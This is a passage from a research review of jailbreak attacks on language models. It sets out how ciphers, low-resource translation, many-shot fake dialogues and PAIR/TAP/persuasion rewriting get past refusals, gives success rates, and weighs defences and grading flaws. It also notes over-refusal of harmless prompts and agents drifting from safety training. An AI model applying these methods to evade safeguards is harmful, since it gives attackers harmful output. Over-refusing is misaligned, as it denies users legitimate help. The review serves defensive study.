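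The two studies agree well where they overlap. Deng and colleagues measured 12.7% for GPT-4 in Bengali, close to the 13.3% in the table, although they used human translators and a different set of requests. However, they classed Bengali as low-resource because it makes up less than 0.1% of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, while Yong and colleagues classed it as mid-resource. Averages for "low-resource languages" are therefore hard to compare across papers. The term also does not mean that a language has few speakers, since Bengali has some 285 million native speakers.

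### What has changed since 2023

Base64 quickly lost its effect on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues got answers to 34% of their requests with it in spring 2023. On the June version, Yong and colleagues got 0.2% and suspected that OpenAI had added protection. The two studies used different requests, so added protection may not explain the whole drop. If OpenAI did patch the model, the patch was narrow, because CipherChat's ASCII codes worked on the same version.

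In more recent tests, simple encodings have rarely worked on small open models. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tested five such models, from Llama 2 7B to Qwen2.5 14B. Base64 succeeded on at most 1.5% of requests and ROT13 on none. Deleting all the vowels from the request worked better, succeeding 9.0% of the time on Llama 3 8B. A plausible reason is that small models can read text without vowels more easily than Base64. If so, the low figures for Base64 and ROT13 are partly due to poor decoding.

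These numbers still depend heavily on the choice of requests and grader. For Base64 on Qwen2.5 14B, the fail-closed study found 1.5%, while *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* found that 20.9% of replies scored above 0.3 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. A reply can score above 0.3 while giving the attacker little help.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) found that all seven models tested gave some harmful answers to obfuscated requests, while four of them gave none to plain requests. This suggests that obfuscation is still a problem, but it doesn't show which encodings are responsible, because obfuscation covers many techniques.

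None of those figures comes from a current flagship model. The closest evidence is the July 2026 test by Timm and colleagues, in which Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every candidate for a universal jailbreak, whether or not it included a transformation. That result doesn't rule out an encoding that works occasionally.

The 2026 evidence on translation is better. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested open models in up to 60 languages. Because language models often refuse to translate harmful text, the researchers first replaced the harmful phrases in each request with labelled blanks. They then had a model translate the harmless remainder and filled in the blanks in the target language. They also made harmless versions by filling the same blanks with innocent words, to measure how often a model refuses a request merely because it resembles a harmful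 one.

| Model | ASR, English | ASR, translated (average) | Harmless twins refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus 70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

In 2023, translation made both OpenAI models tested less safe. In 2026, the effect depended on the model. Llama 3.3 was most vulnerable in English, and Qwen3.5 resisted in nearly every case. Olmo 3.1 had a perfect score in English but was vulnerable in other languages, so an English-only test would have missed the problem. The average attack success rates in 2026 were well below GPT-4's 53% in Zulu, but an average over dozens of languages can hide high rates in a few of them, and the requests and graders were different.

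A developer who only translates an English test set would also miss harms that depend on local knowledge. Neuwinger and colleagues filled some blanks with real local groups, institutions and events, and kept the rest of the wording fixed. These versions succeeded about as often as the generic ones, but often on different requests. Of the requests that succeeded in at least one version, fewer than half succeeded in both.

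Multilingual results also depend on a grader that can read the replies. *Minionese* (2026), a multilingual safety benchmark, translates replies back into English before grading them because its grading model is less reliable in other languages. It then counts every reply that is not a refusal as a success for the attacker. A confused answer would count, which can make a model look dangerous when it is only bad at the language. The "unclear" label from 2023 was a better solution.

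### Decoding before screening

The obvious defence is to decode a prompt before filtering it. The system looks for text that may be encoded, tries the standard decoders, converts look-alike characters, and passes both the original and the results to the filter. Timm and colleagues recommend that filters handle Base64, ROT13, structured data and text inside images.

Filters that lack this step can miss nearly all harmful prompts written in cipher. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, tested two open classifiers, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in 19 disguises. Neither blocked more than 2 of the 100 harmful prompts in any genuine cipher. Both did much better against zero-width characters. On full-width letters, the broad Latin characters found in Chinese and Japanese typography, Llama Guard 3 blocked 85 and WildGuard blocked none.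 A program can convert those letters to ordinary ones with a fixed table, so WildGuard's failure would be easy to fix.

A classifier can miss a harmful encoded prompt because it could not read the text, or because it read the text and still labelled it safe. Decoding the prompt first fixes only the first problem, and more training on verdicts fixes only the second. To tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe, a simple detector applied to the classifier's internal activations, to recognise harmful content in plain text, and then applied it to the disguised prompts. For prompts disguised with zero-width characters, the probe found harmful content in 8 prompts per 100 that Llama Guard 3 had passed, and in 7 per 100 for WildGuard. In those cases the classifier had apparently read the text and still labelled it safe.

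The probe could not settle the question for ciphers. But when asked directly, the language models underlying the two classifiers could not decode 12 and 14 of the 19 disguises, respectively. Without a more capable classifier, an outside decoder is probably the only practical fix for those disguises. The paper credits an earlier system, DecipherGuard, with fixing much of this weakness by decoding prompts before classification.

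A decoder, however, covers only the schemes on its list, and each added layer of encoding multiplies the combinations it must try. An attacker can also invent a code and explain it in the prompt. In 2023, invented codes that replaced individual letters seldom worked. GPT-4 could not use a random alphabet even after ten or more examples. Codes that replaced whole words did work, according to research that Yuan and colleagues cite.

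A theoretical result makes the limit more general. As Zhang and colleagues summarise it, no filter running much faster than the model it protects can separate harmful from harmless prompts in every case. In a 2026 paper, Fairoze and colleagues built on that result to create prompts that the target model could work out but a filter using less compute could not. These prompts defeated four commercial systems and 14 open classifiers. Developers want filters to use little compute because every message passes through them, but saving compute this way can leave the model open to such attacks.

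### Multilingual training data

Decoding does little to stop attacks that translate a harmful request into another language. A system could translate every message into English before screening it, but the translator would be weakest in the languages where the defence most needs it. The alternative is to train the model, or the filter, on harmful requests in many languages.

Deng and colleagues tried this on ChatGPT with only 500 examples that ChatGPT had generated itself, 50 in each of ten languages. The unsafe rate fell from 10.2% to 4.0% for ordinary users, but only from 80.9% to 60.0% when an attacker added the jailbreak prompt. Better language coverage evidently helps ordinary users, such as Bengali speakers, much more than it hinders attackers. Raising the share of safety examples made the model safer but worse at general tasks.

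The 2026 experiments used far more data and found the same kind of trade. Neuwinger and colleagues fine-tuned several small open models on refusals and harmless answers, then trained them further on preferences between their own replies. Three of the results, before and after both steps:

| Model | ASR | Harmless twins refused | Score on school maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 6.3% | 63.3 → 51.4 |
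| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 5.3% | 84.0 → 68.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 19.8% | 83.0 → 76.2 |

Attack success fell sharply everywhere, and almost as much in languages that the training data did not include. That is encouraging, since no developer will collect examples in every language. The losses in mathematics are large, and the researchers think the general instruction data they mixed in may have caused part of them. Olmo's loss was different, as its refusals of harmless twins rose from one in 37 to one in five.

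Filters also need multilingual data, which is scarcer. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) describes a detector trained on 3,471 examples in 11 languages, about 315 per language if evenly spread. Many of the examples came from back-translation, or translating a text into another language and back to get a new wording. According to the paper, jailbreaks and harmless prompts are harder to tell apart in low-resource languages because so few labelled examples exist.

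### Screening the output, the reasoning and the activations

If an encoded request gets past the input filter, an output filter can still stop the attack when the reply is in plain English, because it can judge the reply without knowing how the request was encoded. This fails against attacks like CipherChat, which require the answer in cipher too, unless the output filter can decode it. An exchange classifier has a better chance because it also reads the prompt, which contains the instructions for the code.

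Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Timm and colleagues recommend monitoring this reasoning, since it may contain the decoded request and the model's plan in plain words even when the final answer is encoded or translated. They add that users don't see the reasoning directly, so developers need not train it to follow instructions about style. An attacker who can dictate the form of the answer may then have less control over that of the reasoning. Monitoring only helps if the model does its decoding in the reasoning, and a model that is fluent in Base64 may not need to.

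Monitoring activations avoids that problem. The monitor is a probe on the target model, so in principle it improves whenever the target gets better at reading. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) tested this with five ciphers. It measured AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a random harmful prompt a higher score than a random harmless one, where guessing gives 50%. At first, the model could neither read nor answer the enciphered requests, and the probes scored about 60%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model to understand the ciphers, the same probes scored 98.85% without retraining, compared with 99.90% on plain text.

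Probes can easily mislead the people who build them, though. In the first analysis by Zhang and colleagues, a probe seemed to find harmful content in 77% of prompts written in one Caesar cipher, and Llama Guard 3 had blocked none of them. But the underlying language model could not decode that cipher at all. Harmful and harmless prompts in the test set differed in length, and a probe can score well on length alone. On Llama Guard 3, the probe's readings had passed an ordinary significance test for 17 of the 19 disguises. After the researchers controlled for length and for prompts that the probe had already seen, three still passed. A developer who deploys an activation monitor needs the same controls, or the monitor may work only on prompts that resemble the test set.

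### The cost to honest users

The defence that needs the least compute is to block text that looks encoded. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes detecting such text by counting characters per token. Language models split text into tokens, and common words get their own token, while unfamiliar strings break into small pieces. Text that averages fewer than about 2.7 to 2.9 characters per token, depending on the model, is probably encoded. The method adds almost no compute and identified Base64 with over 99% accuracy on all four tokenisers tested.

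Honest text can also have few characters per token. Programmers routinely paste Base64 data, error logs and long identifiers into chatbots. Languages that were rare in the tokeniser's training data also break into small pieces, and a Chinese sentence seldom has more than two characters per token. A filter with a single threshold could therefore block ordinary speakers along with attackers. It would be safer to let a low count trigger the decoder, then have another filter check the decoded text and decide whether to block it.

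More capable filters also block harmless prompts. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, WildGuard blocked 45 of 100 harmless prompts in plain English. Those prompts were chosen to match the topics of the harmful ones, so the rate on ordinary traffic would be far lower. In tests by Neuwinger and colleagues, GPT-OSS 20B resisted translated attacks almost perfectly but refused 32% to 45% of the harmless twins. The true error rate is probably lower, because human raters accepted only 65% of the "harmless" labels they checked. But Qwen3.5 27B was equally hard to attack and refused only 3.5% of the twins in one test set and 17.0% in the other, so much of GPT-OSS's over-refusal was avoidable.

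A developer could also stop most translation attacks by refusing prompts in every language that its safety training does not cover. About 1.2 billion people speak low-resource languages, according to Yong and colleagues. Without better training data, the model is more likely to give these people harmful answers, but a crude filter may stop them from using it at all.

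## Many-shot prompting

Many-shot prompting starts with a long invented dialogue in which an assistant answers one forbidden question after another, then adds the base request. The request stays in plain words, whereas ciphers and translations disguise it. Against a model trained to refuse baking questions, the prompt might contain a hundred exchanges, called shots, in which a user asks how to make bagels, scones or rye bread and the assistant gives a recipe each time. The sourdough question comes last. The chat models of 2023 usually refused after five shots but often answered after a few hundred.

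### How examples in a prompt change the next answer

Many-shot prompting depends on in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. If a prompt lists English words with their French translations, the model will translate the next English word without being told to. The model's weights do not change, so the learning lasts only as long as the examples stay in the prompt. *Many-Shot In-Context Learning* (Agarwal, Singh et al., 2024) found that hundreds or thousands of examples could override biases from pretraining, which a few examples could not, and that the results were comparable to those of fine-tuning. If examples can have a similar effect to fine-tuning, they can plausibly also undo refusal training, which is a kind of fine-tuning.

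Invented dialogue works well as a set of examples because chat models receive a conversation as one text, with special markers that show who wrote each turn. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, explain that user turns in the training data can contain anything, while assistant turns usually follow the developer's rules. An invented assistant turn therefore appears where the model's own past behaviour would normally be. After a hundred turns in which the assistant complies with harmful requests, another such turn becomes a likely continuation.

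The attack does not need the official markers. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the main study of the technique, replaced the two speakers' labels with unrelated words such as "banana" and "orange" and tracked the model's internal activations. Within a few exchanges, the activations at each new label came to resemble those of the role it replaced. Stripping the official markers from a user's text therefore blocks only one version of the attack.

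### Few-shot priming and real conversations

Few-shot priming uses the same construction with only a handful of examples, and researchers had described it before context windows were long enough for hundreds. No fixed number separates the two. Anil and colleagues use separate names because refusal training seemed sufficient against the short version but failed against the long one. A test with five shots is therefore weak evidence of how a model will respond to two hundred.

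Many-shot prompting uses a static prompt with both sides of the conversation written in advance, so no refusal interrupts the pattern. In a real multi-turn conversation, the target writes its own replies and can refuse at any point. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) includes an adaptive attack of this kind, Crescendo, in which a second model steers the conversation towards a forbidden topic over several turns.

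The two attacks also need different access. Standard many-shot prompting requires an interface that lets the sender supply the earlier assistant turns. In 2024, developer APIs allowed this, but the ChatGPT and Claude.ai websites did not. A website user could still type the whole dialogue into one message with made-up speaker labels.

### What happened as the number of shots grew

Anil and colleagues tested Claude 2.0, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, with up to 256 shots. They ran the main experiment on Claude 2.0 with harmful requests in four categories. Another copy of Claude 2.0, which had agreed with human labels on about 98% of 2,000 examples, graded the replies. The table gives the share of harmful replies.

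| Shots | Violent or hateful | Deception | Discrimination | Illegal or regulated goods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| 32 | 4% | 18% | 8% | 12% |
| 64 | 14% | 37% | 33% | 31% |
| 128 | 29% | 51% | 64% | 40% |
| 205 | 39% | 73% | 68% | 57% |

The attack's success rate was still rising at the longest prompts, which ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. A tester who stopped at eight shots would have concluded that the attack does not work. Other behaviour took fewer shots to elicit. When the examples showed an assistant insulting people who had asked innocent questions, about eight shots were enough to make Claude 2.0 do the same more than half the time.

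The evidence from the other four models is weaker. Anil and colleagues compared all five on yes-or-no questions about personality traits, and with more than 128 shots each model gave the psychopathic answer almost every time. Continuing a run of one-word answers is a much smaller step than writing instructions for a crime, so these results do not show that GPT-4 would have written such instructions.

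A separate group within the team repeated the work with its own code on 200 requests from HarmBench. With 128 shots, the ASR on Claude 2.0 was 31%, while the best black-box attack that HarmBench had tested on that model reached 2%. The replication supports the main finding for Claude 2.0, but the 31% is not directly comparable with the table because the grader and requests were different.

An attacker who can write a hundred forbidden answers on a subject may not need the model's help with it, so Anil and colleagues tested examples from other subjects. For requests about deception, examples about discrimination alone failed, but examples from every category except deception worked as well as examples about deception. In most other categories, mismatched examples succeeded less often than matched ones, but their success still rose with the number of shots. One long block of varied examples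 might therefore work for many requests, including some whose answers the attacker does not know, which makes the technique a candidate for a universal jailbreak.

### The power law

ASR is a poor measure when an attack almost never succeeds, because the tester sees only zeros. Anil and colleagues also measured the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of a harmful answer. If the model gives the answer probability p, the NLL is −ln p, so a lower NLL means a likelier answer. The NLL can fall a long way before the first harmful reply turns up in a sample. Its average over many requests followed a power law in the number of shots n:

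$$\mathrm{NLL}(n)=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The constant C sets the height of the curve, the exponent α sets how quickly examples take effect, and K is the curve's floor, however many shots are used. When K = 0, the curve is a straight line with slope −α on log-log axes.

The table uses an illustrative model with α = ½ and K = 0, so four times as many shots halve the NLL. The middle columns use C = 8, and the last two show the same model after training has doubled C to 16.

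| Shots | NLL, C = 8 | Probability | NLL, C = 16 | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2% | 8 | 0.03% |
| 16 | 2 | 14% | 4 | 2% |
| 64 | 1 | 37% | 2 | 14% |
| 256 | 0.5 | 61% | 1 | 37% |

At four shots, the training looks like a triumph, since the harmful answer has become more than fifty times less likely. But the attacker only has to move down one row. Solving the formula for the number of shots needed to reach a given NLL of L gives

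$$n=\left(\frac{C}{L}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

With α = ½, doubling C multiplies n by 2², or four. The attack takes a longer prompt and then works as before.

These probabilities make sense only for a very short answer, such as "yes". In the experiments with harmful requests, the NLLs reached several hundred because each measured the probability of one exact wording of a long answer. A model can be certain to comply and still be very unlikely to use those words. The NLL is useful for showing a trend, but a tester cannot convert it directly into an ASR. Agarwal and colleagues likewise found that next-token prediction loss, a closely related measure, was a limited guide to performance on ordinary tasks.

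### Whether a defence must damage in-context learning

Anil and colleagues found similar power laws on six harmless benchmarks, including trivia and common-sense questions. They take this as evidence that many-shot prompting works by the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning. If so, removing the weakness might also make the model worse at learning from harmless examples.

They also use a simplified mathematical model to show how such a law could arise. In the model, one component of the network averages a noisy signal from each shot, so with n shots the variance of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The gap between the expected chance of success and its limit then also shrinks as 1/n, which is a power law. They did not test whether real models work this way.

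Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family had larger exponents, so they needed fewer shots. In the illustrative model, raising α from ½ to 1 would cut the shots needed for an NLL of 1 from 64 to 8. The pattern may not be general, because a formula whose exponent does not depend on model size fitted two harmless benchmarks well for an older family of models.

### Training against the attack

Ordinary refusal training and training against many-shot attacks both raised the constant but left the exponent roughly unchanged. Anil and colleagues fine-tuned a model to give harmless answers to many-shot prompts of up to ten shots, then tested it with up to thirty. The model became less likely to give a harmful answer at zero shots, but additional shots raised that probability about as quickly as before. Reinforcement learning on prompts of up to ten shots had the same result. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking*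 (2024), a plain-language account of the study, says that this kind of training "merely delayed the jailbreak".

A delay can be enough if the prompt has a maximum length, but maximum lengths have grown quickly. According to Anthropic, context windows went from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to 1,000,000 or more in some models by April 2024, which leaves room for 250 times as many shots. With α = ½, a developer would have to raise C about sixteenfold (√250) to keep the probability at the maximum length from rising. A lasting fix has to bring the exponent close to zero or raise the floor K. With K = 3, the probability in the illustrative model could never exceed 5%. Neither kind of training moved the floor significantly.

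Ackerman and Panickssery got a more hopeful result than the earlier study, using Llama 3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it on about 4,000 examples, which included many-shot attacks followed by a proper refusal or a polite answer. Half the attacks used the official role markers. The other half used invented ones, as an attacker might if the host strips out the official markers. The table gives the share of replies that one of their two grading models judged inappropriate.

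| Test set | Original model, official markers | Original model, invented markers | Fine-tuned, official markers | Fine-tuned, invented markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, same source as training | 44% | 1% | 2% | 2% |
| Harmful requests, second source | 29% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, third source | 21% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Insults, same source as training | 96% | 73% | 0% | 1% |

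The third set used 28 shots and the others used 48. Fine-tuning also flattened the slope, which it had not done in the earlier study. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute this to the examples that contained invented markers. Without those examples, the model did not generalise beyond its training set.

The range of lengths may explain the disagreement just as well. Anil and colleagues tested prompts three times as long as those in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on attacks of up to 49 shots for harmful requests and 65 for insults, and tested up to 48. Their result shows that training can protect a model at the lengths it covers, but not that the protection extends to longer prompts. On the first test set, the slope was still negative after training, and they projected that jailbreaks would begin at around 256 shots, or 32,000 tokens, which is four times the window they used.

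The low figures for invented markers on the original model may also be misleading. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model partly failed to parse the unfamiliar labels. If so, stripping official markers would protect a larger model less. When Anil and colleagues changed the labels on Claude 2.0 in three ways, the attack became, if anything, more effective.

The fine-tuning did little damage elsewhere. The fine-tuned model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and did equally well on a task that it could learn only from examples in the prompt. This is some evidence that a model can be made resistant without weakening its in-context learning, though it comes from one small model and one task. The quality of ordinary conversation did fall. In side-by-side comparisons, one grader preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the fine-tuned model's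 22%.

### Changing the prompt

Anil and colleagues tried two defences that add text to the prompt without changing the model. They tested both against 205-shot attacks that succeeded 61% of the time without a defence.

The In-Context Defense puts examples of refusals before the incoming prompt. With twenty refusals, the attack success rate fell only to 54%. The attack's examples outnumbered the refusals ten to one, and a defender who wanted equal numbers would have to lengthen every prompt to match the longest attack.

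The Cautionary Warning Defense puts a warning before the prompt and a short reminder after it, which reduced the attack success rate to 2%. So little text may have had such a large effect because the reminder comes after all the examples, just before the model's answer. Anil and colleagues did not measure how often the warning makes a model refuse harmless requests, leaving that to later work. Their attacks also contained no text written to counter the warning, so the 2% applies only to attackers who did not know about the defence.

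### The technique in 2025 and 2026

Later tests suggest that the basic attack has become much less effective against well-defended systems. In experiments by Peng and colleagues, it never succeeded on GPT-4o, although it did on two small open models. To test defences against an unseen variant of the attack, they added more shots, which was sensible because longer prompts had defeated earlier training.

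Sharma and colleagues report that many-shot prompting was "notably absent" from the successful attacks in their bug bounty, although some participants had tried few-shot prompts. Their output classifier is a likely reason, since it reads only the reply and examples in the prompt can't influence it directly. An exchange classifier also reads the prompt, so its developer would be wise to test whether a long run of examples can change its classifications.

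The absence does not show that the underlying model resists the attack. Red teamers also had to get past the classifiers, and the most successful ones did so by rewording questions to sound innocent or by drawing out very long answers that scored well with the grader. They had little reason to spend time on a technique that leaves the harmful request in plain view. A model released without classifiers lacks this protection.

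Research on long prompts gives reasons to keep testing. *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* (2025) compared several model architectures across context lengths and lists safety at every length as an open problem. *LEAPS* (2026) tested harmless pattern learning in GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and other models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens, and found that performance fell significantly as inputs grew. If many-shot prompting relies on the same ability, very long attacks may work less well than its power law predicts. That would be another case of robustness-by-failure, as with ciphers and low-resource languages. A model's ability to recognise a harmful request may also decline as inputs grow.

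As an agent works through a long task by calling tools, its context fills up with its own earlier actions and their results. Anil and colleagues suggested that an agent might learn from this record that breaking a rule earns a reward, and drift away from its safety training with no attacker involved. They also pointed out that an outsider could plant text in a document the agent reads, such as a legitimate-looking textbook. They did not measure either risk. To do so, a developer would have to place the examples in tool results and in the agent's own history, at several lengths up to that of the longest task the agent will run.

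## Rewriting requests with a language model

Unlike many-shot prompting, reformulation disguises the base request by having another language model change its wording, framing or apparent purpose. For example, "How do I bake sourdough bread?" might become a food historian's question about how village bakers made bread before commercial yeast.

A decoder can recover the one original request from a Base64 string, but not from a rewrite in ordinary English. The historian's question could come from a real historian or from somebody who wants a recipe, so a filter has to judge what an answer would let the reader do. Filters that look for improbable text don't help either. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) measured perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts a text, at about 8 to 9 for its rewritten attacks and above 2,000 for GCG's.

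### Single-pass and iterative rewriting

Single-pass rewriting is static because a model rewrites the request once and never receives the target's answer. Iterative rewriting is adaptive because the rewriting model receives the target's answer and rewrites the request again. Persuasion-based rewriting takes its wording from a list of ways people influence each other, and can be used with or without feedback.

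*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, the best-known iterative method. An attacker model writes a prompt and a note on how it improves on the last one. The target answers with no memory of earlier attempts, and a judge model decides whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, answer and verdict and tries again. The researchers ran 30 of these conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, so a request took at most 90 prompts.

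On 100 requests, PAIR succeeded 88% of the time against Vicuna 13B, an open model, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2 7B and never against Claude 2. Successful attacks on Vicuna took ten prompts on average, while GCG used about 256,000 queries per request.

*Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduces TAP, which turns each conversation into a tree. In every round, the attacker writes four variations of each surviving prompt. An evaluator model deletes those that no longer match the original request, the target answers the rest, and the ten highest-scoring prompts go on to the next round. Against GPT-4, TAP succeeded on 90% of requests with an average of 29 prompts, while PAIR succeeded on 60% with an average of 40. PAIR's rate is not the 48% reported above because the GPT-4 version, the requests and the judge differed.

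Mehrotra and colleagues tested which parts of TAP mattered by removing them one at a time in attacks on GPT-4 Turbo. The full method succeeded on 84% of requests. Removing branching lowered success to 48%, even with 40 repeats to make up for the smaller number of prompts. Removing the off-topic check lowered success to 72% and more than doubled the number of prompts used, partly because off-topic prompts could fill all ten places and push out useful ones.

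Prompts saved from such a search often fail on other models. Of 42 TAP prompts that had worked on GPT-4 Turbo, 34 worked on GPT-4o, 6 on Claude 3 Opus and none on Llama 2. However, a new search against Claude 3 Opus succeeded on 60% of requests.

### Persuasion from a taxonomy

In *How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2024) drew 40 persuasion techniques from social science, ranging from logical appeals and expert endorsement to threats. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite any request with a named technique, because safety-trained models often refused to rewrite harmful requests. All 120 training examples were rewrites of one harmful request, yet the resulting model could rewrite others.

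In the first test, GPT-3.5 received 33,600 rewrites of 42 requests that it had refused in plain form. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority did best, succeeding more than 60% of the time on some subjects, and threats did poorly. The ranking changed with the subject. Logical appeals worked well for unauthorised legal practice but less well for political campaigning, where appeals to negative emotion did better. A defender who trains only against the techniques with the highest average success rates would miss some effective combinations of technique and subject.

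In a second experiment, the researchers retrained the rewriting model on 230 successful prompts and tried each technique in turn until one worked. Within ten passes through the list, or up to 400 prompts per request, they succeeded on at least 92% of 50 requests against each of Llama 2 7B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Within three passes, or up to 120 prompts, they succeeded on 68% of requests against Llama 2 7B, 86% against GPT-3.5, 88% against GPT-4 and 0% against both Claude models tested.

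In Zeng and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 by one request out of 50 after three passes, and GPT-3.5 was more vulnerable by the same margin after ten. These results give little support to their suggestion that stronger models may be easier to persuade, which they made because GPT-4 was jailbroken sooner.

### Results on current models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, is the largest recent test. It used 7,826 requests on subjects from malware to medical advice. An apparent success counted only if at least four of five judge models from different companies classified the reply as harmful.

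| Attack | Uses the target's answers | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed disguises from h4rm3l | No | 0.17% | 0.04% | Not run |
| One persuasive rewrite | No | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| PAIR (partial runs) | Yes | 7.66% | 4.70% | Not run |
| TAP | Yes | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |

These rates are far below those of 2023, but rewriting still works much better than encodings and stock role-play. Timm and colleagues tried and failed to find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5. The results here are compatible with theirs, since an attack that succeeds on 5% of requests is far from universal.

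Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1 than against Fable 5, so the higher success rates against Fable 5.1 may reflect a better attacker, a weaker target or both. TAP succeeded less often against Fable 5 than against Opus 4.8, but Fable 5 replied to only 56% of TAP's attempts, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates were nearly equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8. With persuasion, Fable 5 remained much harder to attack than Opus 4.8, even among attempts that got a reply.

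The scorer inside PAIR's attack loop marked about 49% of its attempts against Opus 4.8 as successful, but the five-judge panel confirmed only 15.5% of those successes. An attack loop steers towards high scores and stops at the first apparent success, so it tends to select replies that the scorer has wrongly marked as successful. *D-Judge* (2026) proposes using the loop's dependence on its scorer for defence, by rewording a model's replies so that they keep their meaning but mislead the attacker's judge.

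Results also depend on whether the attacker model will write the attacks. In *ADVERSA* (2026), a multi-turn test with five conversations per target, the attacker model refused to write three of its attacks on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini faced fewer attacks than the other models. Franco avoided this by using open models with their refusals removed. Ordinary assistants can sometimes write the attacks, though. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (2026) gave models such as Claude Opus and Grok 4.20 a short description of the task and let them work out their own arguments. In several pairings of attacker and target, the target wrote essays, on subjects such as flat-earth cosmology, that it refused to write when asked directly. Such essays are much less useful to an attacker than working technical instructions.

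### Feedback or extra tries

PAIR and TAP use both feedback and many attempts, and it isn't obvious which makes them succeed. Several results suggest that the many attempts matter more. Chao and colleagues generally did best with many short conversations rather than a few long ones. In Franco's test, most successes came within one or two refinements. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that several adaptive steps did no better than repeating the first step.

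*WildTeaming at Scale* provides a more direct comparison. Its attacker model combines techniques at random, without receiving the target's answers. It succeeded on 80% of requests against GPT-4, compared with 79% for PAIR, using a similar number of prompts. Some requests may not need rewriting at all. Nguyen and colleagues sent unchanged requests repeatedly and scored 50% with a strict grader.

*ADVERSA*, however, provides some evidence that adapting to the target's answers helps. Its only jailbreak of GPT-5.2 came in the second round, after the attacker had reframed its request in response to the first answer. But both successes against Claude Opus 4.6 came in the first round, before the attacker had an answer to adapt to.

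Feedback probably helps against some targets, but its effect is easy to overstate. In the table above, persuasion used one prompt per request, while TAP's settings allowed about two dozen. A fair test would give single-pass rewriting as many prompts as the loop.

### Semantic drift

A rewritten request may no longer ask for the harmful thing, a problem known as semantic drift. Suppose a model refuses to explain how to make sourdough, but answers when a rewriter changes the question to one about pizza dough. If the tester gives one point each for flour, water, kneading, rising, oven temperature and the sourdough starter, the pizza answer scores five out of six without explaining how to make a starter.

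Rewording questions to sound innocent, which Sharma and colleagues call benign paraphrasing, was also one of the two main ways to score well in Anthropic's bug bounty. The grader compared each answer with points that commonly appeared in helpful-only answers, and it had trouble distinguishing general science from actionable instructions. Sharma and colleagues concluded that red teamers had mostly exploited the grader instead of defeating the classifiers.

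The grader was generous, so individual successes in the bounty are less alarming than their scores make them seem. This generosity doesn't weaken the finding that nobody achieved a universal jailbreak, because it should have made one easier to claim.

Drift can also make an attack look less effective than it is. If the grader compares the answer with the original request, a drifted prompt counts as a failure even when the model answers it in full. The bounty prompts scored only about 16% against a helpful-only model and 14% against one with refusal training. If every prompt that succeeded against the second model also succeeded against the first, the second model answered roughly seven in eight of the prompts that still asked for something harmful. An ASR of 14% would badly understate the risk from those prompts.

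Testers can check whether a rewritten prompt has drifted from the original request. TAP's off-topic check accepts "How can a criminal cut down a stop sign?" as a rewrite of a question about cutting one down, but rejects a question about repairing a fallen sign. *DARWIN* (2026) uses a separate judge to compare the requested action, the intended outcome and any essential targets or constraints. The judge cannot accept a rewrite based on shared keywords alone, and must reject it if unsure.

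A prompt can pass this check and still get a vague, useless answer, so testers also need to examine the reply. The Gemini study compares the reply with a reference answer to the original request and counts a success only if the reply is at least as harmful. For their automated tests, Sharma and colleagues ran each altered prompt on a helpful-only model and discarded it if the answer overlapped too little with the answer to the original question. This catches large changes of subject but may miss the kind of drift in the pizza-dough example, because two answers can share much of their general knowledge and still differ on the one detail that matters.

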